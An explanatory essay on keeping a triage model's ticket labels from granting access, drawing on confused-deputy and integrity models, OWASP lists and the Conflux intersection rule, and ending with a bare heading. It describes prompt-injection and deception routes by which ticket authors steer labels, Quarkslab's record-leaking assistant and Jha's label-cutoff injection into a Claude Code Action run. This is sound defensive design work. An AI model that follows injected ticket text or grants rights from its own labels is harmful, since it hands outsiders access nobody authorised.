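# Why a triage model's output should not decide who gets access, and how to automate around it

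## How a ticket label comes to affect who has access

Help desks, software projects and IT departments receive more written requests than their staff can easily sort, and many now pass the text through a language model first. The model records what each request concerns, which team should take it, how urgent it is and perhaps what to do about it. A language model used this way is a *triage model*, and any value it outputs that another system reads is a *label*, whether that value is a team name, a confidence score or a comment. A label can affect who has access when another program uses it to assign work, start a further program or change permissions. Whoever writes the request influences the label, so if a program grants access based on that label, the writer can gain rights that nobody meant to give.

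A hypothetical help desk receives 1,000 tickets a day from a company's staff, contractors and customers, and 50 of them ask for access to something, such as a shared folder, a reporting tool or the payroll system. For each ticket, the triage model outputs a category (one of 8), a team (one of 12), an urgency, a confidence score and a recommended role, which is a named bundle of permissions. The payroll reader role, for instance, might give access to every salary record in the company, so one value in the role field can stand for thousands of individual permissions.

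At first, a person reads every output before anything happens. If the model picks the wrong team, correcting it takes a few minutes, and if it recommends an odd role, someone calls to check. But even at half a minute each, 1,000 outputs take more than eight hours to read, so the desk has good reason to let software act on the fields that look dependable. This probably happens in stages, without anyone setting out to design an access control system.

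### Two routes from label to access

Before the triage model was introduced, the ticketing system already let members of the assigned team read a ticket and its attachments, because a technician can hardly fix a fault without seeing the screenshot. Once software fills in the team field unattended, its choice among 12 teams also determines who can read the attachments. Suppose a manager opens a ticket about a colleague's sick leave, attaches the medical certificate, and the model labels the ticket hardware support instead of human resources. A group of outside contractors can then open the certificate, although nobody edited a permission, and the access log shows only team members reading a ticket in their own queue. If the desk runs the model again after each reply, a contractor who can reply to a ticket can also try to get it moved into the contractors' queue.

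The other route is more direct. After some months, an administrator notices that reviewers accept almost every recommended role, and adds a rule that when the category is "access request" and the confidence score is high, the provisioning program (the software that assigns roles to accounts) grants the recommended role at once. This program runs under an administrative account that can grant any role in the company. Access requests no longer wait in a queue, and although the triage model's instructions and permissions have not changed, its output now has the effect that an administrator's approval used to have. The reviewers' high acceptance rate is also weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because it comes from a period when a person checked each recommendation, so a ticket's author had little to gain by manipulating it.

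### Who is asking, and who may decide

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how AI agents come to act with other people's permissions, distinguishes authentication from authorisation, which organisations often confuse. *Authentication* establishes who or what is making a request, while *authorisation* is the decision whether a given party may perform a given action on a given resource. A contractor who signs in to the help desk with a password and a code from a phone has been authenticated, but that does not determine whether they may open payroll records. Authentication also covers only the account that submitted the ticket. The ticket's text may include a forwarded email or a pasted error log from someone whose identity nobody has checked.

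A *principal* is a person, program or agent that can hold permissions and can be the author of information. The employee, the contractor, the customer and the provisioning program are all principals, and the provisioning program's account holds more permissions than any of the others. Surapani and colleagues require that the right principal has authorised the specific action in that context, as well as that the program requesting it holds a valid credential. The provisioning program's credential is always valid, so what matters for a payroll grant is whether somebody entitled to grant payroll access decided to grant it in this case.

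*Privilege escalation* happens when someone influences an action they had no permission to cause, whether or not they intended to. This is wider than the everyday sense of the term, in which an intruder acquires an administrator's rights. It includes the case of the medical certificate, because the manager's wording influenced the routing and the manager had no permission to show a colleague's certificate to outside contractors.

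*Prompt injection* is text in a model's input that makes the model follow the text's author instead of the operator. The desk's operator told the triage model to classify tickets, but an injected passage in a ticket makes it output a role chosen by the passage's author. Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorisation, in which the system acts on outside text with the authority of the person or organisation it works for. They observe that an email inbox both needs protection and is a source of hostile instructions, and the same is true of a ticket queue.

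A ticket's author can also influence its label without prompt injection, by lying. For example, a contractor can falsely write that they moved to the finance department on Monday. A triage model that follows its operator's instructions exactly may then recommend a finance role, because a new member of finance would need one. Even perfect protection against prompt injection would not prevent this.

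### The confused deputy

The remaining term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts a "nearly true" episode at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about language features in a file in its home directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

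The customer had no rights to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it could not indicate whether it was writing a given file on its own behalf or the customer's. A program is called a *confused deputy* when, like this compiler, it has more rights than its requester and the requester gets it to use them for the requester's purposes.

Hardy finds the obvious patches inadequate. Banning output to the home directory would block people who have legitimate reasons to write there. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to extend the check for each new one. The company added a way for the compiler to state whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler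 a capability for the output file, and could give only capabilities the customer already held.

He also asks when the code went wrong. He answers that it was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. To foresee the trouble, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Similarly, the invented desk's triage model was adequate for sorting tickets, and the trouble began when an administrator connected the role field to the provisioning program. Reviews of the model alone, before and after that change, would have found no difference.

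At the desk, the provisioning program is the deputy because it has the rights to grant roles. The triage model may have no rights itself, but it turns the contractor's request into a role name and passes that name to the provisioning program. In one respect this is easier to abuse than Hardy's compiler. His customer had to find out the name of the billing file, whereas a contractor can describe the access they want in ordinary words and the triage model will supply the role name.

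Quarkslab, a security company, built a small medical assistant to show the same fault in a language-model system. A logged-in patient talked to the model, which used a tool that fetched whichever record number the model gave it, so one patient could read another's history. When the builders instructed the model to serve only the logged-in patient, a direct request for another patient's record failed, but a request inside a document that the user sent still succeeded. They fixed the fault in the tool by checking the record number against the user's session. Quarkslab wrote the assistant to break it, so the exercise doesn't show how common the fault is. The model was also a small one from 2024, and a newer one might have resisted the request in the document, but the fix does not depend on the model resisting it.

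### Three failures that leave the same log entry

Suppose an audit finds that a contractor has the payroll reader role because the provisioning program granted it based on a ticket's label. This could have happened in at least three quite different ways.

One possibility is an accidental misclassification. The contractor wanted to see their own payment statement, wrote "payroll access", and the triage model recommended the role that gives access to everyone's statements. If the model gets 2% of access requests wrong (a figure chosen only for illustration), the desk should expect about one such error a day among its 50 daily requests. Better models and clearer forms reduce the number of errors. Nobody chooses who receives the mistaken access, so most of these errors will be useless to the people who receive them.

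The contractor may also have steered the label, through prompt injection or a plausible lie. The 2% figure doesn't apply in that case, because it describes tickets written by people who were trying to be understood. A contractor who wants a particular label could perhaps reword the ticket and resubmit it until the model assigns that label.

The label may also have been correct. The contractor openly asked for the payroll reader role, and the triage model output "access request", "payroll reader" and a high confidence score. Each value accurately describes the ticket, so an accuracy test would count the output as a success, and an investigator would find no fault in the model. The fault is in the downstream rule, which treats a description of what the contractor asked for as a decision that the contractor may have it. The field's name makes this easy to miss, because "recommended" sounds as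 though someone had weighed the contractor's entitlement. The ticket did not contain the facts needed to judge entitlement, and the high score meant only that the request was easy to classify.

This last case matters most for design because improving the model would not prevent it. The desk would still grant payroll access to anyone who asked for it clearly. Fixing the rule would prevent this and also limit the harm from accidental errors and from steering.

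### What OWASP calls the problem

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks to help developers and security staff set priorities. Two of its current lists are relevant to the desk. OWASP (2026) published the latest Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. The companion list covers agents, which are systems that plan and carry out actions over several steps. It has 2026 in its title, but OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025.

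Improper output handling sounds like the closest category to the automatic grant. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, the entry from the previous edition, defines it as insufficient validation and handling of a model's output before it reaches other systems. The entry likens this to giving users indirect access to additional functions, and lists privilege escalation as a possible result. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, which gives similar advice, distinguishes the problem from overreliance, where people trust a model's accuracy too much. When the desk's reviewer stopped reading, the desk exchanged one of these problems for the other.

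Most of the entry's examples, though, involve output that another program executes, such as shell commands, database queries or scripts in a web page. Encoding and sanitising make such output harmless as code, but they would not stop "Payroll reader", which contains no code and is a correctly spelled value from the approved list of roles. The entry's broader advice, to treat the model like any other user, fits the desk better, since a well-designed system doesn't let users acquire a role by typing its name. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Top 10 für LLM-Anwendungen 2026* (2026), the new edition still puts that advice first.

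OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers more of the desk's problems. It describes a vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever caused the malfunction, and attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. The desk's provisioning account has excessive permissions because it can grant any role, and the missing approval step gives the system excessive autonomy. This description covers both honest errors and deliberately manipulated labels. It fits a correctly labelled request poorly, because the model did not malfunction, but one of the entry's remedies still applies, which is to implement authorisation in downstream systems instead of relying on a language model to decide whether an action is allowed.

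The agent list adds identity and privilege abuse, which OWASP illustrates with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. The security vendor Adversa AI paraphrases the category as the exploitation of inherited credentials, cached tokens, delegated permissions or trust between agents. This category would clearly apply if the desk gave the triage model its own credentials and let it call the provisioning program directly.

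In the 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. That fall doesn't show that unchecked labels have become safer, because practitioners' judgement supplied three quarters of the ranking and 6,639 recorded incidents supplied the rest (Constantin, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, 2026). Prompt injection kept first place, although incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may well be right, though the count would look the same if practitioners overestimated the danger. Either way, OWASP's advice to assume that hostile text will eventually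 get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model's output can reach, is sound.

A ticket is good evidence of what its author wants and claims. But before the provisioning program grants a role, it should check other records for whether the contractor's engagement is still running, which department they work for, and whether the owner of the payroll system has approved the request. Ideally, the contractor cannot edit those records.

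## Why a label carries no more authority than the text behind it

A triage model's label depends on the ticket it reads, and almost anyone who can contact the help desk can write that ticket. Computer scientists worked out the consequences of this kind of dependence in the 1970s and 1980s while studying *integrity*, the protection of information against improper changes, as distinct from confidentiality, which concerns who may read it.

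### Biba's low-water mark

In 1977 K. J. Biba of the MITRE Corporation proposed giving every program and file an integrity level. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program that reads a file with a lower level than its own drops to that level, and it can change only files at or below its current level. However many programs then copy, combine or reword the information, the result never has a higher level than the original.

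Suppose the help desk uses level 3 for personnel records, level 2 for text from employees and level 1 for text from anyone else. The triage model starts at level 3 and drops to level 1 when it reads a contractor's ticket. Its role recommendation is then at level 1, even if the model also read a personnel record. The list of who holds which role is at level 3, so the recommendation must not change it.

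Designers of AI agents have recently returned to this rule. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for the memory that agents keep between tasks, gives any derived memory the lowest authority of its inputs and cites Biba for the idea. *SPA* (2026) applies the same reasoning to what a language model writes. A summary of a low-integrity email is itself low-integrity, so an attacker cannot use the model to "launder" text into input that is trusted for a sensitive action. The same reasoning applies to a label, which is in effect a one-word summary of a ticket.

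*SPA* also lowers the trust of any action that happens only because of low-integrity data, even if the action contains none of that data. Suppose an administrator, to be safer, ignores the recommended role and grants a fixed starter role whenever the category is "access request". The ticket's author would still determine whether the grant happens, even though they would no longer choose the role.

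### What it would take to trust a ticket

Under Biba's rule, information can only lose trust. This is a problem for businesses, because much of the information they rely on began as something a person typed. In a 1987 paper on commercial security, David Clark and David Wilson described a way for untrusted data to become trusted. They separated the two kinds of data and allowed users to change trusted data only through certified programs called *transformation procedures*. A transformation procedure that receives untrusted input must either turn it into valid trusted data or reject it.

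In a simple case, such as a payroll form that accepts a new bank account number, the program can check the number's length and check digits, confirm that the logged-in employee is changing their own record, and reject anything else. An auditor can read the code and establish what it will do with every possible input, though this is hard work even for ordinary programs. Katzke and Ruthberg's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (1989) explains in its summary of Clark and Wilson's model that they tried to minimize certification because it is generally much harder than having the system enforce a rule.

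Nobody can certify how a triage model will treat every text a person could write. Its developers can't work this out by reading its code, so they have to rely on testing a sample. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes a version of this point within a longer impossibility argument, stating that there are infinitely many ways to express the same content and that finite training cannot certify that a model will treat them all alike.

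If a designer wraps the model in a small program that accepts only role names from an approved list, an auditor could certify only that the accepted role exists. Clark and Wilson also require someone to verify that trusted data matches the real world, and the wrapper cannot check whether the contractor moved to finance or whether the payroll owner agreed to anything.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

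Web engineers may expect a technical fix because they have seen one for a similar problem, SQL injection. In this attack, someone types SQL, a language for querying databases, into a web form, the application pastes it into its own query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query and the user's values separately, so the database never interprets a value as an instruction.

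In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. A database treats instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model receives the operator's instructions and the ticket as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to prioritize the operator's instructions or by marking the ticket as data. But the model still doesn't inherently distinguish instructions from data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

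He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair its compiler, but he expects some risk to remain in any system that lets a language model read untrusted text. He advises putting more effort into safeguards that don't use a language model and that limit what the system can do. He also recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. This is close to Biba's rule, but it uses permissions instead of levels.

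The "may never" judgement about prompt injection concerns a young field and could turn out wrong. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data* claims a proof, but only for models that process instructions and data through shared representations without an enforced separation, so it may not apply to other architectures. Even if prompt injection were solved, labels still shouldn't grant access, because a contractor could lie about moving to finance without injecting any instructions.

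### Permission from everyone who influenced the action

A single scale of trust works badly for a help desk. The payroll owner may grant access to payroll but not to the firewall, while the network engineer may do the reverse, and neither is more trustworthy in general. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), a design for controlling what AI agents can do, keeps the names of the people involved instead of reducing them to a trust level. Under its definition, an action escalates privilege if any principal who influenced it lacks permission for that action when it takes place.

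Influence here includes supplying a value the action uses, such as an account name, and affecting which action the model selects, who receives it or whether it happens. The definition applies equally to injections, lies and honest requests, so nobody has to decide which of these a passage was.

The resulting rule intersects the permissions of everyone involved. If *X* is the set of principals who influenced an action, the system may perform only the actions in

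Permitted(*X*) = { *a* : every principal in *X* may perform *a* }.

Adding a principal to *X* can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that no rule using only the recorded principals and their current permissions can allow more actions without letting some escalation through. A designer who wants to allow more actions therefore needs better information, such as a more precise record of which text influenced which action.

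Suppose the triage model recommends the payroll reader role, with a high confidence score, for the contractor who claims to have moved to finance. Two principals influence what happens next. The contractor wrote the ticket, and the administrator wrote the model's instructions and the rule that acts on its labels.

| Action the labels could trigger | May the administrator do it? | May the contractor do it? | Result |
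|---|---|---|---|
| Put the ticket in the access-request queue | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Ask the payroll owner for a decision | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Grant the contractor the payroll reader role | Yes | No | Refused |

The confidence score doesn't affect the result. Neither does the provisioning program's own account, because its broad permissions don't make up for the permission the contractor lacks.

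If the payroll owner had written the ticket to request the role for a colleague, both principals would have had permission and the program could have granted the role. But if the owner had pasted in an outside auditor's email explaining why the colleague needed access, the auditor would have joined the set of principals, and the rule would have blocked the grant even if the email was harmless.

Surapani and colleagues describe the information such a check needs as two graphs. One records who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other records where each piece of content came from. An ordinary access check at the desk uses only the first graph, but the second shows that a contractor's ticket prompted the grant.

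### The same words from two authors

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also give a short proof that the missing information cannot come from the model. Two tickets could have exactly the same text, asking the desk to give a certain account the payroll reader role, with one written by the payroll owner and the other by the contractor. A defence that uses only the model's input has no way to distinguish them. If it is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, it must either grant both requests, including the contractor's, or refuse both, including the payroll owner's.

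The two tickets show that, under worst-case model behaviour, no deterministic defence of this kind can stop every unauthorised action while still allowing the authorised ones. The paper concludes that, under the same condition, no such defence can guarantee that it never admits an unauthorised action. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a defence that refuses everything never admits one, though it also completes no tasks, as the paper acknowledges. The argument doesn't refer to error rates, so a better model wouldn't remove the difficulty. Choosing at random wouldn't help, because both tickets would have the same chance of success.

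If the desk told the model who wrote each ticket, the two inputs would differ and the proof would no longer apply directly. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) goes further, adding new components that let the application supply the text's origin as a separate signal during generation. This may well make models harder to hijack. But the author's identity would still come from the desk's own records. Ordinary code can compare it with the list of permissions, and sending it through the model first only adds a step that might go wrong.

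In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) write, "If the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." They work for a company that sells access controls for AI agents, but this claim follows from the design and doesn't rely on their test results. They propose judging a system by what happens when an attacker controls everything the model outputs. At the desk, that means assuming the contractor can type directly into the role field.

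*Same Facts, Different Decision* (2026) offers a guarantee that holds even if an attacker manipulates the model. It applies to models that, like a triage model, output a typed decision, such as a choice from a list or a score. A gate outside the model produces the final decision, which depends only on inputs the attacker did not write. An attacker can therefore change the model's answer but not the final decision. The guarantee assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same inputs, which was only approximately true in the experiments. It also assumes that only the application records where each entry came from, and that it does so correctly.

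A model is still needed. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that permissions alone can't determine which of two permitted actions a task requires. The contractor is allowed to have the ticket sent to either the payroll owner or the network team, and someone or something has to read the ticket to tell which is appropriate.

### What the guarantee assumes

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's main theorem is that no action the rule allows will escalate privilege, provided that five assumptions hold:

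- Every action that the rule covers goes through the check. An old script that reads the role field and grants access by itself would break this assumption.
- Provenance is accurate, which means that the record identifies the principal behind every input that influenced the action.
- The software applies the intersection rule correctly. The proof concerns the rule, and a programmer can still make a mistake in implementing it.
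- The program performs exactly the action that passed the check, and rechecks permissions at that moment. If permissions change in between, it fails closed, which means that it refuses the action.
- The set of influencing principals is known and contains at least one name. Without this, a ticket with no recorded author would pass every check, because a statement about "every principal" in an empty set is trivially true.

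Buckley and Schroeder de Witt consider accurate provenance their assumption most open to challenge, and ordinary office habits can break it. A technician who copies a contractor's message into a new ticket becomes its recorded author, and the contractor is no longer in the set of authors. The theorem therefore requires the record for any new text to include everyone who wrote its sources. Most ticketing systems probably don't keep such a record when someone copies and pastes text.

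Deliberate interference can be harder to detect. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe an attacker who controls a message gateway, delivers a harmless message from a trusted person and withholds a conflicting one. At the desk, the payroll owner might email a request for a colleague to get a role and withdraw it an hour later, but the gateway might deliver only the first email. The record would correctly name the payroll owner as the author, yet whoever controlled the gateway would have caused the grant. The theorem doesn't cover this case because the record omits someone who influenced the action.

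The theorem also takes the organisation's permissions as given. If somebody mistakenly gave all contractors the right to assign payroll roles, the rule will let them do so. Two people who each have permission can still collude. The result concerns only safety. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt don't claim that a system under this rule would get much work done, and their benchmark runs covered only tasks that read information, so the runs provide no evidence of how many legitimate actions the rule would block.

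### Endorsement

The contractor may really have moved to finance, in which case the payroll owner should be able to approve the request. The intersection rule alone doesn't allow this, because the owner's approval adds a principal to the set without removing the contractor, who still lacks permission. The desk needs *endorsement*, a defined step by which a trusted party or check raises the trust given to information from an untrusted source. Clark and Wilson's certified procedures and a person's explicit approval are both forms of endorsement.

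Endorsement is useful only if an attacker can't trigger it, so several recent designs restrict it. *ClawMMU* lets only the owner raise authority. *PerMIT* (2026), another design for agent memory, lets a value from an untrusted source reach a sensitive action once the user has confirmed that exact value for that tool. At the desk, the payroll owner would confirm "payroll reader, for this account, until 31 March", because clicking "approve" beside the contractor's own description would let the contractor set the details. *PerMIT* keeps a confirmation for as long as the relevant copy of the data remains, which would be a poor choice for access to salaries.

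For riskier changes, the desk could require more than one approval. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) raises trust in a piece of information only when at least two independent principals support it, an idea taken from Clark and Wilson's separation of duties. Principals count as independent if they use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate administrative domains, so one person with two accounts doesn't count twice.

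An automatic check can also endorse information, within limits. *APPA* (2026) sets in advance the most trust each such check can assign, so that an unvetted classifier cannot make untrusted data count as trusted. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of programs that call language models, an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data led the program to make it. The corresponding mistake at the desk would be to let the triage model choose the approver. A contractor could then word the request so that it goes to a friendly manager, whose approval would be genuine but worth very little. A fixed table of each system's owner avoids this.

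In Conflux, endorsement can change who counts as the author of a piece of information, but it cannot create permissions. The payroll owner can therefore adopt a contractor's payroll request but not a request for firewall access, which the owner has no right to grant. This is in some tension with the theorem, which requires the record to include everyone who influenced the grant, because the contractor still influenced it in the ordinary sense. Once the desk removes the contractor's name because the owner approved, that grant depends on the owner's judgement and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. That seems reasonable, provided the owner really looks at the request.

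### Objections

Suppose the triage model predicts the payroll owner's decision correctly 99 times in 100, while the clerk who used to handle access requests managed 95. The owner's approval is still necessary, because even a colleague who can always guess what the owner will say isn't entitled to sign on the owner's behalf. The approval also matters in practice, because the 99%, like the 2% error rate in the earlier example, applies only to tickets from people who aren't trying to steer the label.

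*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) uses the term "judgment integrity" for a model's ability to reach the same decision when someone adds persuasive but irrelevant material, such as self-promotion in a scientific paper under review. A model could do well on ordinary tickets and still lack this ability. Even a model with it would have to respond to relevant claims, such as the contractor's false statement about moving to finance.

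Giving the triage model its own permission to grant roles changes nothing under the intersection rule, because the contractor remains in the set. Better accuracy is still useful because it means fewer misdirected requests reach the payroll owner.

Clerks can be fooled too. A contractor can telephone the desk and tell the same story about finance, and a clerk who grants the role because of the call has made the same mistake as the provisioning program. Biba's reasoning applies to the clerk's note of the call just as it does to a label. Organisations have long dealt with this by limiting what one deceived person can do. In the purchasing example from the 1987 workshop, different people submit the requisition, issue the order, receive the goods and authorise payment. This is a reason to put similar limits on the triage model.

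Unlike a triage model, a clerk can ring the contractor's manager. A clerk may also become suspicious at the third odd request in an afternoon, whereas a model that reads each ticket separately has no record of the first two. The payroll owner can also formally appoint a clerk as a deputy, who then has the authority to decide and is accountable for the decision.

Many useful actions are open to anyone who can submit a ticket, even outsiders, who have hardly any permissions. Customers may already have their requests sorted, queued, answered and forwarded to the right department, so a label can trigger all of these without giving them anything new. This answers the strongest objection to the rule, that it could make triaging text from outsiders pointless. The organisation still has to decide some cases, such as whether a customer may have an engineer woken at night, but the same question arises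 with an emergency telephone line.

That leaves the desk's 50 daily access requests, most of which will need endorsement. If each takes a system owner two minutes, the owners will together spend an hour and forty minutes a day, far less than reading every output took.

The rule can still block legitimate work when a program has read more than it needed to. Biba noticed this in his own scheme, where a program could lock itself out of files it needed by reading the wrong file, and only a restart would restore its level. The desk can reduce the problem by restarting the triage model for each ticket. If the model reads 50 tickets together, the desk has to assume that all 50 authors influenced every label. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that the order of events also matters. A program that gives new employees their standard roles from personnel records can do so before it reads any tickets,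 so no ticket author has influenced those grants.

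## Tracing which outputs lead to access changes

The guarantee in *Conflux* covers only actions that go through the permission check, so a designer has to find every action a label can cause before choosing controls. Probably nobody at the invented help desk has a complete list, because each person or team knows only about the connection they set up. One team configured the ticket queues, an administrator wrote the provisioning rule, and somebody in another department may have connected the ticketing system to a chat channel.

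### The procedure

The designer needs access to the configuration of every system involved, and then works through five steps.

1. List every field the triage model outputs, including free text such as comments. Where a field has fixed values, list those too, because one value may have an effect that the others don't.
2. List everything that reads each field. Readers include assignment rules, workflows that start when a label changes, webhooks (messages that one system sends another when something happens), chat bots that respond to mentions, and other agents.
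3. For each reader, note the account it acts under, what that account may do, and what the reader checks before acting.
4. Write down whatever the reader changes or outputs, treat it as a new field, and go back to step 2. Stop when a full pass finds nothing new.
5. Mark every link where the reader does something that the ticket's least privileged author could not have done directly.

The comparison in step 5 has to be with the author's access, not the previous program's. If two programs in a chain share a powerful account, access doesn't increase between them, so a reviewer who compares only adjacent programs will see no problem. The increase happened earlier, when a customer's text first influenced what that account did.

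Step 2 is the easiest to get wrong, because a field doesn't come with a list of everything that reads it. It also helps to work backwards from the accounts that can grant roles, open records or start privileged jobs, and find out what triggers each one. A designer can also put a rare but harmless word in a test ticket and search the logs of neighbouring systems for it. This traces free text but not fixed values.

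Suppose the help desk now also lets the triage model post a short comment on each ticket, and has connected a few more programs since the provisioning rule was added. The help desk's trace might look like this.

| Output | What reads it | Account the reader uses | What changes | Do rights increase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | Monthly report | Read-only reporting account | A number in a chart | No |
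| Team | Queue rule | Ticketing system's own account | Team members can read the ticket and its attachments | Yes |
| Urgency | On-call program | On-call service account | "Critical" gives an engineer temporary administrator rights | Yes |
| Confidence score | Review rule | Ticketing system's own account | A high score skips the reviewer | Yes, because a check disappears |
| Category, confidence score and recommended role | Provisioning program | Administrative account | The requester receives the role | Yes |
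| Payroll reader role, once granted | Nightly copy of role members to the reporting tool | Reporting tool's service account | The requester can also export salary reports | Yes |
| Comment | Email to everyone on the ticket | Mail account | Recipients read the comment | Only if the model can read records that they can't |
| Comment | Chat bridge to a staff channel | A staff member's account | The comment appears as a message from staff | Yes |
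| Message in the staff channel | Password-reset bot | Bot's service account | A message in the right form resets a password | Yes |

Two of these rows, the salary exports and the password resets, start from something other than an output of the triage model. The designer finds them only by repeating step 2 for what earlier readers produced. The on-call row counts as privilege escalation even though the engineer who receives the extra rights is a trusted employee, because a customer who writes a sufficiently alarming ticket can cause a grant of administrator rights that no customer is allowed to make.

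### The account behind each reader

Most of the documented examples come from GitHub, a site where software projects keep their code, perhaps because outsiders can read a public project's automation. GitHub calls a ticket an *issue* and a proposed change to the code a *pull request*. A *workflow* is a script that GitHub runs when something happens in a project, such as somebody opening an issue or adding a label. The script uses a *token*, a credential that determines what the script is allowed to do.

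A label's further effects can depend on which token was used to add it. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, if a workflow labels an issue using the standard token that GitHub supplies, other workflows that respond to that label don't start. They do start if it uses a personal access token, which a user creates so that software can act as that user. A team that replaces the standard token with a personal one to fix an unrelated problem can therefore make a label start workflows it didn't start before, without changing the triage model. The restriction on the standard token, which GitHub designed to prevent endless loops, also has exceptions. For example, a pull request that a workflow opens with the standard token can start other workflows once someone with write access approves them.

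In Jira, Atlassian's ticketing product, the name attached to a rule can mislead a reviewer. Atlassian's *Automation Rule Actor vs Automation Rule Owner* distinguishes the owner, who created the rule, from the actor, whose account carries it out. By default, the actor is a built-in user with permissions on all projects. Atlassian's *Mention in the Jira Automation documentation how exactly permissions work (lookup issues)* describes how this lets a rule look up tickets its creator isn't allowed to see and email the creator their details. The account column in a trace should therefore name the actor. The trace also has to include readers that only fetch information, because they can expose restricted tickets.

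### Assignment can open records

Many ticketing systems let administrators limit who can see a ticket. Atlassian's *Restrict users to see only assigned or reported issues in Jira* explains how to do this by giving access to the "Current Assignee", whoever that is at the time. In its example, a user called Mary can see a ticket once someone assigns it to her. If she is neither the assignee nor a member of the developers' group, she can't. Atlassian's *Restrict users to only see their assigned work items in Jira Cloud* describes the same method for the hosted version.

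This is a sensible way to narrow access, since otherwise everyone in a project can often read everything. But it gives the assignee field the same effect as the help desk's team field, and searching the logs for permission changes won't reveal the new access, because it is logged as an assignment. Reassigning the ticket removes Mary's access, but she keeps any attachments she has already downloaded.

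### A label can start a privileged job

Software projects often run automatic tests on pull requests from strangers, which means running strangers' code. GitHub normally gives these tests a read-only token and withholds the project's secrets, such as passwords and deployment keys. Its `pull_request_target` trigger, introduced for jobs such as labelling and commenting, provides a more powerful token and the secrets. Some projects used this trigger to run strangers' code, which meant the code could steal the secrets.

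GitHub Security Lab suggested running the workflow only if the pull request had a label such as "safe to test", indicating that someone with write access had vetted the code. The label worked as an approval because outsiders can't assign labels. The Lab recommended this only as a temporary fix, since reviewers make mistakes and a stranger could change the code after a maintainer added the label but before the job started. GitHub now has an automated check for this error. The check's documentation, *Improper Access Control*, advises projects to start the job only when somebody adds the label, and to run the exact version of the code that the labeling event identifies.

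Neither measure helps if a triage model can add the label. The convention depends on every labeller being a person with write access who has looked at the code. A project that gives a triage model general permission to label pull requests also lets it add "safe to test", probably without noticing. A stranger's description of their change could then influence whether their code runs with access to the project's secrets.

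A label can also take effect long after someone adds it. In GitHub's example of incorrect use, the workflow starts whenever new code arrives and then checks for the label. Adding the label with the standard token would not start any workflow, but this one would find the label the next time the author submitted code. A trace therefore has to include programs that read a label later as well as programs that respond when it changes.

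The names of such labels don't always sound like approvals. In one project that GitHub Security Lab examined, the label "preview" started a job that built a website and deployed it with a service account's key. A model sorting pull requests might well apply "preview" to anything that changes the site's appearance.

GitHub has been closing the most common version of this hole. In June 2026, it announced that its standard tool for fetching code would refuse a stranger's pull request in workflows of this kind (GitHub, 2026). From 2 December 2026, it will also block the trigger by default in public projects that have no policy of their own, according to its *Securely using pull_request_target*. Projects still have to trace workflows that start from a comment and run a stranger's code, because these carry the same risk.

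A collaborator with GitHub's "triage" role can only manage labels and comments, but can still affect a privileged job. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes how this could happen in Claude Code Action, Anthropic's software that lets its Claude model work on a project's issues and push changes. A maintainer authorised a run by adding a label, and the software was supposed to ignore comments written after that. But it took the cutoff time from the most recent use of the label without checking who had applied it, so a triage collaborator could move the cutoff by applying the label again and get a later comment into the maintainer's run.

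In Jha's tests, a value from such a comment ended up in a file that the run committed and pushed. The tests used a local stand-in for the model, so they show that the comment reached the run, but not how often a real model would act on it. Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity, and Jha had seen no confirmed fix by 24 August 2026. Jha recommends using the same event for the permission check and the cutoff. A triage model that can comment and manage labels has the same two powers as that collaborator, and strangers can influence how it uses them.

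### A comment can count as a command

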